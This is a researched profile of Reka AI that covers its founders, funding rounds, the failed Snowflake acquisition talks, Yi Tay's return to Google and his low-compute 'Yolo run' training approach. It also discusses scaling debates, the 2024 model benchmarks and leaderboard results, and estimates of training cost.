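# Reka AI's leaders and their bet on building AI models with little compute

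## Reka's founders, its funding and the changes at the top

Reka AI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that trains its own models. Its early models handled text, images, video and sound, and since 2026 it has also built models that produce actions for robots. Dani Yogatama, who spent six years at the AI laboratory DeepMind, co-founded the company in 2022 and is its chief executive. Training a capable model from scratch is expensive, and the laboratories best known for it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have far more chips, staff and money than Reka has ever had. Yogatama and the other founders bet that a small group of good researchers could still build models that matter.

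Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model, which engineers measure in chip-hours or arithmetic operations (FLOP). Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, so a "19B" model has 19 billion of them. Scaling means improving models by increasing their size, training data and compute. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date. A multimodal model handles several kinds of data, such as text, images, video and sound. A developer who releases a model with open weights publishes its parameters so that others can download the model and run it themselves.

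Reka already existed in 2022 but launched publicly in June 2023. Rob Toews is a partner at Radical Ventures, the venture capital firm that put in the first outside money. He wrote in *Custom AI models for the enterprise*, published the week of the launch, that Radical had led the seed round and taken a board seat "last year at the company's inception". Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Said to Be in Talks to Buy Reka AI* (2024) also gives 2022. DigitalToday, a Korean technology news site, described Reka in 2026 as in its third year, apparently counting from the public launch.

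### Five researchers

Toews said Radical worked with Yogatama, Cyprien de Masson d'Autume and Qi Liu in the months before Reka existed. All three had spent time at DeepMind.

Yogatama held a fellowship at the University of Tokyo and then earned a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University in 2015, according to SXSW London's speaker biography, *Dani Yogatama*, which also lists an adjunct post at the University of Southern California. The Decoder's *Generative AI startup Reka emerges from stealth with $58 million* reports that he spent 2015 at Baidu's AI laboratory in Silicon Valley and 2016 to 2022 at DeepMind, where he rose to senior staff research scientist. He contributed to the speech recognition system DeepSpeech and to AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft. De Masson d'Autume, Reka's first chief technology officer, was a staff research engineer at DeepMind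 over the same years. He worked on Gopher, a large language model (a model that learns to produce text from huge quantities of it), and on AlphaCode, which writes computer programs.

Liu knew Yogatama from a DeepMind internship. According to Liu's homepage, the internship ran from July 2020 to June 2021 and Yogatama was one of four advisers. Liu had earlier worked at Facebook's AI research group and Microsoft Research, earned a doctorate at Oxford, and became an assistant professor at the University of Hong Kong.

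The other two founders were recruited later. One of them, Mikel Artetxe, came from Meta. Artetxe co-wrote the 2022 paper on OPT, a family of language models that Meta released with a logbook of the team's infrastructure problems, and another paper that year on a network design that trained up to twice as efficiently as competing designs. Both were useful preparation for a company that would have to train models cheaply on whatever hardware it could rent.

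Yi Tay joined last, in March 2023, after Yogatama had spent more than six months persuading him. Tay had been at Google Brain, then Google's main AI research group, since 2019. According to an earlier version of his homepage, he co-led work there on the language models PaLM-2, UL2 and Flan-2. Reka made him chief scientist. Tay (2024) later wrote in *Returning to Google DeepMind* that giving up a comfortable position for a startup "was really scary", which may partly explain why he took so long to persuade.

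Reka's five founders had worked almost entirely in research. The closest their published biographies come to experience of starting a business is a prize that Liu won in a business plan competition. The technical team that built Reka's early models was small for a company trying to compete with Google. Tay put it at fewer than 15 people. The technical report on those models lists 25 authors, including all five founders, so his count presumably leaves out some part-time or occasional contributors.

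### The money, and the talks with Snowflake

According to Toews, Reka planned at its launch to offer businesses language models that were private, secure and cheap to run. It would train one large model and then use distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the behaviour of a large one, to make compact versions that customers could own and run themselves. Its first product, Yasa, was an assistant for businesses that could chat about images as well as text and was then in a closed test. Appen, a data supplier, and Snowflake, which sells cloud software for storing and analysing data, had already signed up as commercial partners.

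The Decoder reported $58 million in funding for Reka, led by DST Global Partners and Radical Ventures. Toews reported $50 million for the Series A round (usually a startup's first large one), which DST Global led. The $8 million difference is probably the 2022 seed round, though neither account breaks down the total. Snowflake's venture arm also took part in the 2023 round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snowflake in talks to acquire AI model developer Reka AI for $1B+* (2024). Investors valued the company at about $300 million.

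Less than a year later, Snowflake was reportedly in talks to buy the whole company for more than $1 billion. Bloomberg Law carried the Bloomberg report, which cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, on May 16, 2024. The price was over three times Reka's 2023 valuation, but Snowflake could afford it, with a market value of $55 billion according to CRN's *Snowflake Eyes Reka AI Buy For $1B To Boost Generative AI, LLMs*. There was also a precedent. In the week of Reka's launch, Databricks, Snowflake's main competitor, had agreed to pay $1.3 billion for MosaicML, another young company that developed generative models.

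The talks were over within a week. Bloomberg reported their end, again from unnamed sources, in Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Talks to Acquire Reka AI Said to Fizzle With No Deal* (2024). The full story, which Bloomberg (2024) syndicated, gives no reason for the breakdown and doesn't identify which side walked away, and neither company commented on the talks. It is therefore unclear whether the founders turned down a billion dollars. Snowflake may equally have lost interest, or the two sides may never have reached a firm offer. Snowflake had an alternative to buying Reka, since it had released its own language model, Arctic, that April, and its customers could already run Reka's models on their data inside Snowflake.

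Snowflake invested in Reka again in July 2025, when it joined the chipmaker Nvidia and others in a $110 million funding round that valued the company at more than $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake, Nvidia Back New Unicorn Reka AI in $110 Million Deal* (2025). The article compared this valuation with the same 2023 figure of about $300 million, this time from PitchBook, a firm that tracks private companies. Fourteen months after the failed sale, Reka was still independent and was valued at roughly the price Snowflake had reportedly discussed. This is decent evidence that investors believed in the company, but weaker evidence that its models were good, because investors and large technology companies were chasing young AI firms of many kinds in 2025.

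The public record doesn't settle how much Reka has raised. Its two announced totals add up to $168 million, the figure given in *Reka* by LabIndex, an anonymous directory of AI laboratories. But when Tay left in late 2024, before the $110 million round, he wrote that Reka had already raised more than $100 million "in batches". If so, at least $42 million came in between the launch and his departure without a public announcement. The $110 million announced in 2025 may have included some of that money, in which case $168 million may be about right. If all of the $110 million was new, Reka has raised more than $210 million. Either way, the company was working with what Tay called a relatively small amount compared with other teams training models of this kind.

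### Tay goes back to Google

Tay's departure was the first known change among the founders. It was also the change most directly relevant to Reka's bet on building models with little compute, because he was the chief scientist and probably had the strongest record of the five in training large language models. After about a year and a half at Reka, he returned to Google DeepMind (Google had merged Brain and DeepMind in 2023) as a senior staff research scientist, again reporting to Quoc Le.

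Tay explained his departure in *Returning to Google DeepMind*. He valued what he had learned about building a company, but his main reason for leaving was that "I still identify more as a scientist / researcher than anything else". The intensity of startup work had also taken a heavy toll on his health. He left on good terms, proud of the early models, and wrote that the company was in good hands.

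The post also shows how hard it is for a small company to keep someone like Tay, whom Reka had needed six months to recruit. Former colleagues at Google kept in touch and dropped "low-key nudges" about coming back. Le checked in throughout the eighteen months. Jeff Dean, Google's most senior AI scientist, had dinner with Tay in Singapore and reminded him that Google was great, and a Google recruiter stayed in contact for more than a year.

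Tay did not mention the failed sale when he explained why he left. That autumn The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that some founders were leaving their startups for bigger rivals after exploring acquisitions that they never signed. It ran the story under a photograph of the Reka team. Tay left about half a year after the talks with Snowflake ended, but that timing is the only evidence of a link, and his own explanation is enough to account for his departure.

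Tay did not give a shortage of compute as a reason for leaving Reka. He did write about having to deal with unreliable chips and suppliers there, but as something he had learned from. A year later, in *2025 introspections*, Tay (2025) was glad to be back at Google and "back to TPUs", the company's own AI chips, and to what he called its legendary infrastructure.

Tay has since moved from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, to reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts at a problem and learns from rewards for the good ones. In 2025 he co-led the training of Google's Gemini model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. According to Latent Space's podcast interview *Captaining IMO Gold, Deep Think, On-Policy RL, Feeling the AGI in Singapore*, four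 "captains" across three time zones trained the competition version in about a week. They had dropped AlphaProof, DeepMind's earlier specialised system for mathematical proof, because they thought a general model should be able to do the job by itself. During the contest, professors in Australia typed in the problems as the organisers released them. Google then launched the model to the public as Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

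Over roughly the same period, according to Latent Space, Tay's team at Google grew from a dozen researchers to more than 300, at least twenty times the technical staff he had counted at Reka. He and Le also founded a Google DeepMind team in Singapore, which Tay leads and means to keep small. By late 2026 his homepage listed him as a principal research scientist working on post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, and "RSI", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. He also wrote there that he had co-invented a "new paradigm" widely used across the latest Gemini models, but didn't explain what it was. The page didn't name Reka but described a "short sabbatical" at a startup that achieved "unicorn" status, a valuation of over $1 billion, which Reka reached some months after he left.

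### Who remains, and the merger with Moonvalley

Of Reka's five founders, Yogatama certainly still held a senior post there in the second half of 2026, and Tay had certainly left. It is less clear whether the other three remained. LabIndex still listed de Masson d'Autume as chief technology officer in mid-2026, but an anonymous directory can easily keep listing someone who has left. Liu's homepage still invited people to apply for jobs at Reka in November 2025. The University of Hong Kong's *Professor Liu, Qi* lists him as an assistant professor and director of a degree programme in financial technology, but doesn't mention Reka. He may well have worked for both from the beginning. Artetxe's 2025 papers are mostly about Basque language models and translation, with co-authors from outside Reka. He might have taken a new job or simply kept his academic ties. Reka's team page, *We Research,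 Build, and Learn Together*, describes company retreats but doesn't name any officers.

In June 2026, Reka merged with Moonvalley, a Toronto video-generation startup. According to Reka's June 9 announcement, Mateusz Malinowski and Mikołaj Bińkowski joined its research leadership, along with a team of researchers and engineers. Malinowski had been a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind and Bińkowski a senior research scientist there, and both had been key contributors to the models that became Veo, Google's video generator. The announcement doesn't include more specific titles for them, so it is unclear whether either took over Tay's old job.

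Reka called the deal a merger, while The Information called it an acquisition by Reka. According to DigitalToday's summary of The Information's report, which drew on two unnamed sources, Reka paid entirely in shares, so Moonvalley's owners would have received part of the combined company and no cash. Moonvalley was founded in 2023 and trained its models on licensed video to avoid copyright disputes. It had raised $154 million from General Catalyst, Khosla Ventures, Y Combinator and others, nearly as much as Reka's two announced totals combined. That such a well-funded company accepted shares in another startup suggests its prospects alone were not good. The Information's reporters concluded more broadly that developing models is expensive, that compute is getting harder to secure, and that startups specialising in images or video also face copyright trouble. Reka's leaders would presumably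 dispute this interpretation, but it describes the problem that Reka's founders thought they could get around.

The merger also confirmed a change of direction. According to DigitalToday, after the Snowflake talks Reka had already moved from frontier models to software that lets businesses search and query their video and images. With the merger, it took up what it calls physical AI, meaning models that perceive, simulate and act in the physical world, for example through robots. The combined team was to focus on a model called WLAM, which learns partly from egocentric video (footage from the point of view of the person doing a task) and plans its actions by simulating what would happen next. Malinowski argued that combining simulation and reasoning in one system would let a robot work out the consequences of an action before taking it. Reka listed uses including wearable devices, media,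 intelligent robots and "autonomous defense".

"Physical AI is fundamentally a research problem," Yogatama said in the announcement. That view suits a company with strong researchers and little compute, and it extends Reka's founding bet of 2022 to a new field. In October 2026, after the merger, Reka released a research preview of *Rho-1* (2026), a 19B-parameter model that works with text, images, video and robot actions in a single network.

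## What Yogatama and Tay have said about scaling

Yogatama made his fullest case for a small laboratory in a newsletter interview, Cerebral Valley's *Reka AI*. The interview is undated but must be from 2025, because he referred to Reka's 2024 models as last year's releases. He said "I do not think that we need tens of billions of dollars" to push AI forward. He didn't claim that money and chips were irrelevant. Reka chose its strategy because it was competing with companies that had hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the graphics chips on which most laboratories train their models.

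Reka would focus on efficient infrastructure for training and running models and make only a few research bets. Yogatama said most of its algorithmic advances came in post-training, from reinforcement learning and from imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good behaviour.

Investing in infrastructure and post-training is a sensible way to spend a small budget. Yogatama called infrastructure the hardest technical problem Reka had faced, but once a company has built it, every later idea is cheaper to test. Post-training starts from an existing model, so researchers can try a new method without paying for pretraining again. Yogatama also expected the cost of developing models to keep falling, and put Reka's at under $10 million a model. He said his customers cared about privacy and cost as well as performance. A company can satisfy such customers without having the world's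 best model.

Reka's researchers give the technical side of the argument in an undated essay on reasoning, which dates from 2025 or later because it mentions DeepSeek's R1 model. They define reasoning as the ability to break a complex goal into steps, check them and backtrack when something is wrong. They found distillation surprisingly effective at producing this ability, and a strong base model needed few examples. But a model that only copies examples has trouble going beyond them. With reinforcement learning, it can find strategies that nobody has shown it. DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero used reinforcement learning to reach superhuman strength at board games. The researchers therefore call reinforcement learning a "necessary ingredient for self-improving systems".

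Reinforcement learning is still expensive. Reka's researchers expect limited gains from the easy version, in which a model answers mathematics problems without tools. Training with tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, adds delays, and someone has to keep inventing harder tasks whose answers a computer can check. To save training steps, Reka first trains its own products on human and synthetic examples, then uses reinforcement learning. Richer laboratories can buy training environments from startups. In the 2026 interview with Tay, the host of Latent Space said that OpenAI and Anthropic were paying at least seven figures for them.

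Yogatama's statements from 2026 are less specific. In June he described physical AI as a research problem. In October, after the entrepreneurs' network Endeavor selected him as a member, he said that Reka was still focused on building frontier AI for the global market (Alfianto, 2026, *Bukan Sekadar Pengguna AI, Founder Asal Indonesia Bangun Teknologi yang Dilirik Global*). Neither remark mentions compute or repeats the claim about tens of billions of dollars. The word "frontier" fits poorly with DigitalToday's report that Reka had moved away from frontier models after the Snowflake talks, unless Yogatama meant the frontier of a narrower field.

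### Tay's Yolo runs

Tay wrote about the same problem from the perspective of someone who had to train the models. In *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness*, published in early 2024, Tay compared how large laboratories scale up their models with what Reka could afford.

A large laboratory develops a model in stages. Its researchers train many versions with 1 billion parameters, varying settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each training step. They compare the best settings again at 8 billion parameters, then at 64 billion, and only then move to 300 billion. Some changes that help a small model don't help a large one, and working in stages lets researchers find many of these before testing them becomes very expensive.

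The trials take a lot of compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so even with the same data, one trial at 64 billion parameters uses as much as 64 trials at 1 billion. A proper comparison needs several trials at each size. Reka didn't have the compute for this, so it relied on what Tay called Yolo runs, from "you only live once".

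Jason Wei, a frequent co-author of Tay's who was then at OpenAI, described the "Yolo run" in a passage that appears in the notes to Latent Space's 2024 podcast interview with Tay, *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*. Researchers normally learn to change one thing at a time, which is reliable but slow. In a Yolo run, the researcher changes many things at once, chooses the settings largely by intuition and starts training an ambitious new model without testing each part first. A single bad setting can ruin the run.

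Experience matters because slightly better judgment on each choice can make a training run much more likely to succeed. Suppose a run depends on ten independent choices, and a researcher has a 90% chance of getting each one right. All ten will be right only about 35% of the time, so the laboratory should expect to pay for nearly three attempts. If the chance for each choice rises to 98%, the run will succeed about 82% of the time. Tay gave a similar explanation for Reka's results. He and several colleagues had trained large models before, so they had what he called a "strong prior" about what works and needed to test far fewer options.

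The design of the network was one example. Tay told Latent Space that he found these choices easy because he had run so many architecture experiments at Google. For one paper there, he and his co-authors had tested many modifications of the transformer, the standard design for language models, and most made no difference, so Reka didn't need to run those experiments again.

"Yolo" exaggerates a little, because Tay's team made a few short trial runs before training the 21B Reka Flash and the 7B Reka Edge. Tay said a trial with 4 billion parameters was enough to reveal a model that was going badly wrong. He couldn't predict how good a model would be, but was confident that the team could improve it quickly once the first human evaluations came in.

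### Late and broken chips

For much of 2023 Reka had less compute than it had ordered. Tay left Google around the start of April, but most of the chips didn't arrive until December because Nvidia's H100 was delayed. For a long time the company had 500 of the older A100s and was committed to a supplier that kept postponing delivery. Reka Flash came out in February 2024, and no more than five people had worked on pretraining.

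Once the chips arrived, they often failed. Reka rented clusters of hundreds to thousands of chips from several suppliers, and their quality varied so much that Tay called the process a "hardware lottery". Some clusters failed every few hours because of bad cabling or faulty GPUs. All the chips in a training job work on the same model, so one bad node (a server with several chips) could stop the whole job. Other clusters ran more steadily but had very slow file storage, which made it hard to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume. Tay thought saving a 20-billion-parameter model on a slow system might take half an hour. Saving often slowed training, but saving less often meant losing more work in each crash. Some suppliers also deleted checkpoints by accident.

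Suppliers were unlikely to cover these losses. Tay said that if one bad node stopped a large job for four hours, the supplier would consider refunding that node, but the customer had lost four hours on every node in the job. Engineers took turns watching the jobs and got little sleep.

Tay had avoided most of this at Google. He once left a 20B model called UL2 training for a month by accident, and the job never failed. On rented GPUs, he wrote, it would have failed within days. He wasn't sure Google's TPUs were better, and thought the competence of the people looking after them might matter more. Google's researchers could also reach their data and programs from almost anywhere, while Reka had to set up each cluster separately and move terabytes of data between clusters.

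The team responded by building tools to monitor jobs and save checkpoints faster, and by installing its own file system. These changes raised the share of the chips' theoretical capacity that training used. In his 2025 interview, Yogatama described Reka's infrastructure as one of its strengths.

### Tay on scaling laws and efficiency

Although Tay had trained models with little compute, he thought scale mattered. Much of the 2024 podcast is about scaling laws, the formulas researchers fit to experiments to predict how a model improves with more parameters, data and compute.

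The best-known scaling rule is the Chinchilla rule, named after a DeepMind model. It gives the balance of model size and data that should produce the best model for a fixed amount of training compute. Parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, so a laboratory with four times the compute should double both. The usual shorthand is about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter.

Tay thought many people mistook this balance for a limit beyond which a model would stop improving. The rule covers only the cost of training, but a company also pays whenever someone uses the model. Small models are cheaper to run, so it can make sense to train one on far more data than the rule recommends. Reka trained its 7B model on 5 trillion tokens, over 700 per parameter. Eventually the extra data brings too little improvement to justify its cost, though Tay admitted it is hard to say where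 to stop. As examples of the opposite mistake, he gave BLOOM and OPT, the Meta family that Artetxe had worked on, which were large models that turned out badly after training on too few tokens.

When the host brought up Phi, a family of small models whose developers hoped to train them on much less data, Tay replied that "you cannot cheat the scaling laws". He later made a partial exception for mixture-of-experts models. These use only some of their parameters for each token, so they can have more parameters without doing more arithmetic, which Tay called a way to "slightly cheat the scaling law".

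Tay also believed in emergent abilities, skills that small models lack and that appear rather suddenly in larger ones. He and Wei had written an influential paper about them. Critics replied, in a paper known as the Mirage paper, that much of the suddenness came from how researchers scored the tests. If Tay was right, emergence is a problem for a laboratory that can only afford small trials, because a trial of a 4B model may reveal a broken setup but can't show an ability that only appears in a much bigger model.

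Tay saw a similar problem in research on efficiency. Many papers propose a replacement for some part of the transformer that uses less compute, and test it at around 1 billion parameters. Models of that size often score no better than chance on common benchmarks, so a difference between 50 and 54 means nothing. A replacement that works at 7 billion parameters may still disappoint at 200 billion, and "it's very hard to tell until you scale up". A design that reduces the number of parameters can also make a model run three times slower if it suits the chips poorly.

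For multimodal models, Tay preferred early fusion, in which a single model learns from text, images and other data together from an early stage. The alternative is late fusion, in which developers train language and vision models separately and then join them. The host thought people chose late fusion because they couldn't afford to train from scratch. Tay partly agreed, but mainly blamed company structure, since language and vision researchers had usually worked in different teams. A small company can avoid that problem by having one team. It still needs enough compute for early fusion, which doesn't let it start with a language model that someone else has paid to train and attach a vision model.

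By January 2026 Tay was back at Google, and he told Latent Space that it was wrong to see the previous five years as nothing but scaling. He said nobody could have reached today's models by spending enormous sums on an older network without the transformer's attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others. He thought good ideas were still arriving, and in greater numbers as the number of researchers grew. But his own suggestion for coping with a shortage of data was to use more compute on each token. According to the podcast's summary, the leading closed laboratories were pulling further ahead of open models because their researchers' ideas build on one another. That is partly an argument for talent over compute, but it also favours a company with as many researchers as Google. Tay might be expected to hold this view because he now works there, although he had also seen the problem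 from Reka's side.

### Why laboratories with little compute tend to follow

The research group Epoch AI makes the opposing case in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which is mainly about Chinese companies and developers of open models. Its argument also applies to Reka, probably with more force. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, put together. A company in their position can try to invent better methods, copy its rivals' methods or train on the output of its rivals' models. To close the gap, it has to gain more from this than its rivals do, because efficiency gains that everyone shares leave it just as far behind in compute.

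Epoch AI accepts that scarce compute can encourage invention. A risky idea that fails wastes less compute when the training run is small, and DeepSeek has produced several notable methods for saving compute. But AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, and some innovations, including the transformer, help more as training runs get larger. Rich labs can also pay for the best researchers. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are around twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google.

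Copying is more promising. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several laboratories produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. But large laboratories can also copy small ones, and a follower still has to work out what the leader did and train a new model while the leader makes further progress.

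Epoch AI thinks that distillation helps most. A model with 32 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek's R1 scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on a few benchmarks and worse elsewhere, and the owners of the best models can refuse to share them. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can narrow a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. Reka's essay also describes distillation as effective, whereas Tay had said in 2024 that models based on it were "not that interesting" to him.

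One reply is that a fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model that scored 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question to run. Less than 18 months later, the price for the same score was 0.04 cents a question, about 750 times lower.

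This greatly helps a company that trails the leader. If training costs fell at the same rate, which they may not, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model in about 11 months. Reka has probably had closer to a hundredth, judging by Tay's clusters of hundreds to thousands of chips and the hundreds of thousands that Yogatama attributed to larger companies. It would then need almost two years, and by that time the leader would have used the same savings to train a better model.

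Some customers won't mind the delay. Shutterstock, which licenses stock photographs, agreed in 2024 to use Reka's models to write captions and other descriptions, and captioning a photograph doesn't get harder every year. But cheaper AI also lets larger companies cut their prices for the same work. Epoch AI itself notes that some laboratories may choose to compete on cost instead of building the most advanced models. Yogatama's case is much stronger for a company that competes on cost than for one trying to build the most advanced models.

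### Where the views part

Tay and Epoch AI disagree about how far experienced judgement can replace large experiments. Tay could cite models that a few people had trained with very few trials. But he also wrote that Reka's Yolo runs had "fortunately" turned out well, and startups whose runs fail are less likely to publish essays about them. His judgement came largely from years of experiments on Google's chips, so Reka benefited from compute Google had already paid for. That experience could become less useful as methods change. Tay had almost no background in reinforcement learning when he returned to Google, but said he adapted easily because research skills carry over. This supports his view of judgement, although he had Google's compute when he made the change. Wei wanted people who could make Yolo runs work to have as many GPUs as they asked for.

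The other disagreement is about whether efficiency gains stay with the small laboratory that makes them. Yogatama's case depends on Reka keeping at least some of them. Epoch AI expects large laboratories to get good ideas from published work and new hires, then apply them with far more compute. Secrecy can slow this down, and Tay declined to describe Reka's exact architecture on the podcast. But he joined Google a few months later and took his experience with him. Reka's infrastructure work is harder to copy, but much of it recovered capacity that Google's researchers wouldn't have lost. Specialising may give Reka a more lasting advantage, since Epoch AI accepts that a laboratory can save far more compute when it needs only a narrow set of abilities. That advantage would shrink if larger laboratories pursued the same abilities.

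## What Reka's models show about working with little compute

Reka's 2024 models are long out of date, but they are still the best test of the founders' bet because outsiders compared them with the leading models of the time. *Reka Core, Flash, and Edge* (Ormazabal, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes all three. Edge has 7 billion parameters and Flash has 21 billion. The paper doesn't give a size for Core, the largest, but Reka later listed it on a web page as having 67 billion.

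All three models have the same basic design. An encoder converts images, video and sound into a form that a decoder can use, and the decoder writes only text. The design closely follows PaLM, which Tay knew well from Google, with a few standard improvements. One of these, grouped-query attention, reduces the memory a model needs to run. A language model stores data called keys and values for every token it has read, and with this technique several parts of the network share one set.

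Flash learned from about 5 trillion tokens of text and Edge from 4.5 trillion. About a quarter of the data was code, 30% related to science and technology, and a quarter came from web pages, though these categories overlap. Roughly 15% was deliberately multilingual, covering 32 languages. The team preferred new text to repeated text and otherwise set the proportions by hand after a few small trials. After pretraining, they trained the models on example answers and then with reinforcement learning, using another Reka model to score the models' answers.

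### Core against GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini

Core was still in training when Reka launched it in April 2024. The table gives the percentage scores that Ormazabal and colleagues published. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K tests school arithmetic, HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. MMMU and VQAv2 contain questions about images, and the Perception Test contains questions about video.

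| Test | Core | Flash | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.2 | 75.9 | 86.4 | 86.8 | 83.7 | 81.9 |
| GSM8K | 92.2 | 85.8 | 92.0 | 95.0 | 94.4 | 91.7 |
| HumanEval | 76.8 | 72.0 | 76.5 | 84.9 | 74.4 | 71.9 |
| GPQA | 38.2 | 34.0 | 38.1 | 50.2 | 35.7 | 41.5 |
| MMMU | 56.3 | 53.3 | 56.8 | 59.1 | 59.4 | 58.5 |
| VQAv2 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 77.2 | – | 77.8 | 73.2 |
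| Perception Test | 59.3 | 56.4 | – | – | 54.7 | – |

Core scored about the same as GPT-4, but according to a footnote, the comparison used an older version of GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus beat Core on all five tests for which both have scores, including by 12 points on GPQA. Core did best on video. Ormazabal and colleagues say it also beat Gemini 1.5 Pro there, but the score they used was for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. They copied rivals' scores from other publications instead of testing those models themselves, so differences of a point or two don't mean much.

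The small models were arguably more impressive for their size. Edge scored 66.2 on GSM8K, against 46.4 for Google's Gemma 7B and 35.4 for Mistral 7B. It scored lower than Gemma on only one of eight tests. Flash beat the 314-billion-parameter Grok-1 on all four tests that Grok-1 had a score for.

Reka also paid an outside company to have people compare the models' answers without knowing which model had written them. Each rater saw a prompt with up to four answers and scored them. There were more than four models, so Reka collected several sets of ratings for each prompt, each for a random selection of models. The text test used over 1,000 prompts covering subjects such as creative writing, reasoning and coding. More than 40% of the prompts in the image test asked for a description of a picture.

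Reka converted the ratings into Elo scores, as used in chess, ignoring the weakest preferences. If one model leads another by *d* points, its expected share of wins is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). On text, GPT-4 Turbo scored 1227, Claude 3 Opus 1185 and Core 1091. The 94-point gap between Opus and Core implies that raters would prefer Opus about 63% of the time. On images, Core came second with 1130, behind GPT-4V with 1201 and ahead of Opus with 1073.

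Human raters are expensive, so Reka used Core in their place during development. Reka gave Core a prompt, a reference answer and a model's answer, and Core scored the model's answer from 1 to 100. On the image test, Core ranked the models in the same order as the human raters did, except that it swapped Flash and Opus, which were nearly tied. This is a sensible saving for a small company, but Reka's models could end up tuned to score well with Core without giving better answers, so the final check with people mattered.

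### Seventh place on the leaderboard

Reka chose the prompts for its own tests, but visitors write their own on the LMSYS leaderboard, a public website where they see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Core entered in seventh place in May 2024, according to Latent Space. Reka then had about 20 employees (22 according to VentureBeat's *Reka releases Reka Core*), and at most five of them worked on pretraining. By comparison, Google's Gemini paper had 950 authors.

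The podcast's introduction calls Core the fifth best model in the world, probably counting one model per company. Seventh place is also less exact than it sounds, because LMSYS gave models a shared rank when the votes couldn't clearly separate them. In mid-May, Core was in a group of good models just below the leaders. Its rating of 1195 was four points below Claude 3 Sonnet's and six above that of Command R+, from the Canadian startup Cohere.

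Still, the votes are good evidence that Reka's own results were honest. Reka's paid raters had put Core slightly above Sonnet and 29 points above the June 2023 version of GPT-4. On the public leaderboard, where strangers typed whatever they wanted, Core was level with Sonnet and 30 points above that version of GPT-4.

A chat leaderboard measures which answers people like. Visitors may reward a pleasant style or miss a mistake, and most of them ask fairly ordinary questions, so their votes are weak evidence of how well a model handles hard science questions or long programming tasks. The votes also didn't cover video, where Core performed best.

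Reka's models also fell behind quickly on the leaderboard. OpenAI released GPT-4o in the middle of May, and it was immediately rated 1289, 94 points above Core. Meta's free Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters had already passed Flash. It came out in April and was soon rated 1154, against 1148 for the February version of Flash, which is more than twice the size. In early 2024, five good people could train a model close to the best in the world, but they had to train another one soon afterwards to stay close.

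### Did each model cost less than $10 million?

Yogatama told Cerebral Valley that Reka's models had cost less than $10 million, presumably meaning each. Reka has published enough information to check whether that figure is plausible, though it hasn't published its bills.

At its peak, Reka had about 2,500 H100 chips and 2,500 A100s. If an H100 rented for $2.50 an hour and an A100 for $1.50, renting all of them would cost $10,000 an hour. Ten million dollars would then buy 1,000 hours, or about 42 days.

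Over 90% of the chips arrived in mid-December 2023, about four months before Core came out in April. Renting all of them for 120 days would have cost $28.8 million. That is well over $10 million, but the chips also had to train Flash and Edge, run experiments and serve customers.

The size of the models gives a second estimate. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so Flash needed 6 × 21 billion × 5 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP. An H100 can do around 10^15 operations a second in theory, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, training Flash would take about 440,000 chip-hours and cost $1.1 million. It would take a month on 600 chips, which is consistent with the several hundred H100s and several weeks that Ormazabal and colleagues mention. Edge would cost around $330,000.

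Core is harder to estimate because Reka never published how much text it was trained on. If its 67 billion parameters were trained on 5 trillion tokens, as Flash's were, it would have needed about 2 × 10^24 FLOP and cost $3.5 million. Twice as much text would bring the cost to $7 million. Training on images and video would add to all of these figures. Even so, Yogatama's claim is believable if he meant the chips used in the final training run of each model.

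Yogatama's figure is much less believable as the full cost of producing a model. A company also pays for failed runs, small trials, data licences, human raters and chips that sit idle after a breakdown. One of Reka's suppliers at first had more than 30 node failures a week in a cluster of only 100 chips. Salaries alone could easily exceed the cost of the final run. If Reka's 22 employees cost $300,000 each on average, a modest guess for this field, that would be $6.6 million a year. The larger laboratories have these costs too, so it would be unfair to compare Yogatama's figure with another company's total budget.

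### Flash 3 and the new Edge

In March 2025 Reka released Flash 3 with open weights. It has 21 billion parameters, like the first Flash, but it is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Reka trained it from scratch, gave it synthetic and public examples to copy, and finished with a form of reinforcement learning called RLOO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and RLOO rewards each answer according to how much better it is than the average of the others. This saves memory and compute because it doesn't need the additional network that Reka's 2024 method used to predict how well an answer would score.

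Reka described Flash 3 as competitive with o1-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model, and as the best open model of its size. In its launch announcement, Reka acknowledged that QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, did much better on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, though the two were about equal on the 2025 one. Reka suspected that QwQ had been trained on some questions from a programming test, because it scored higher than any other model. Flash 3 took up 39 gigabytes, or 11 when compressed, compared with 64 and 18 for QwQ, so it could run on a cheaper computer.

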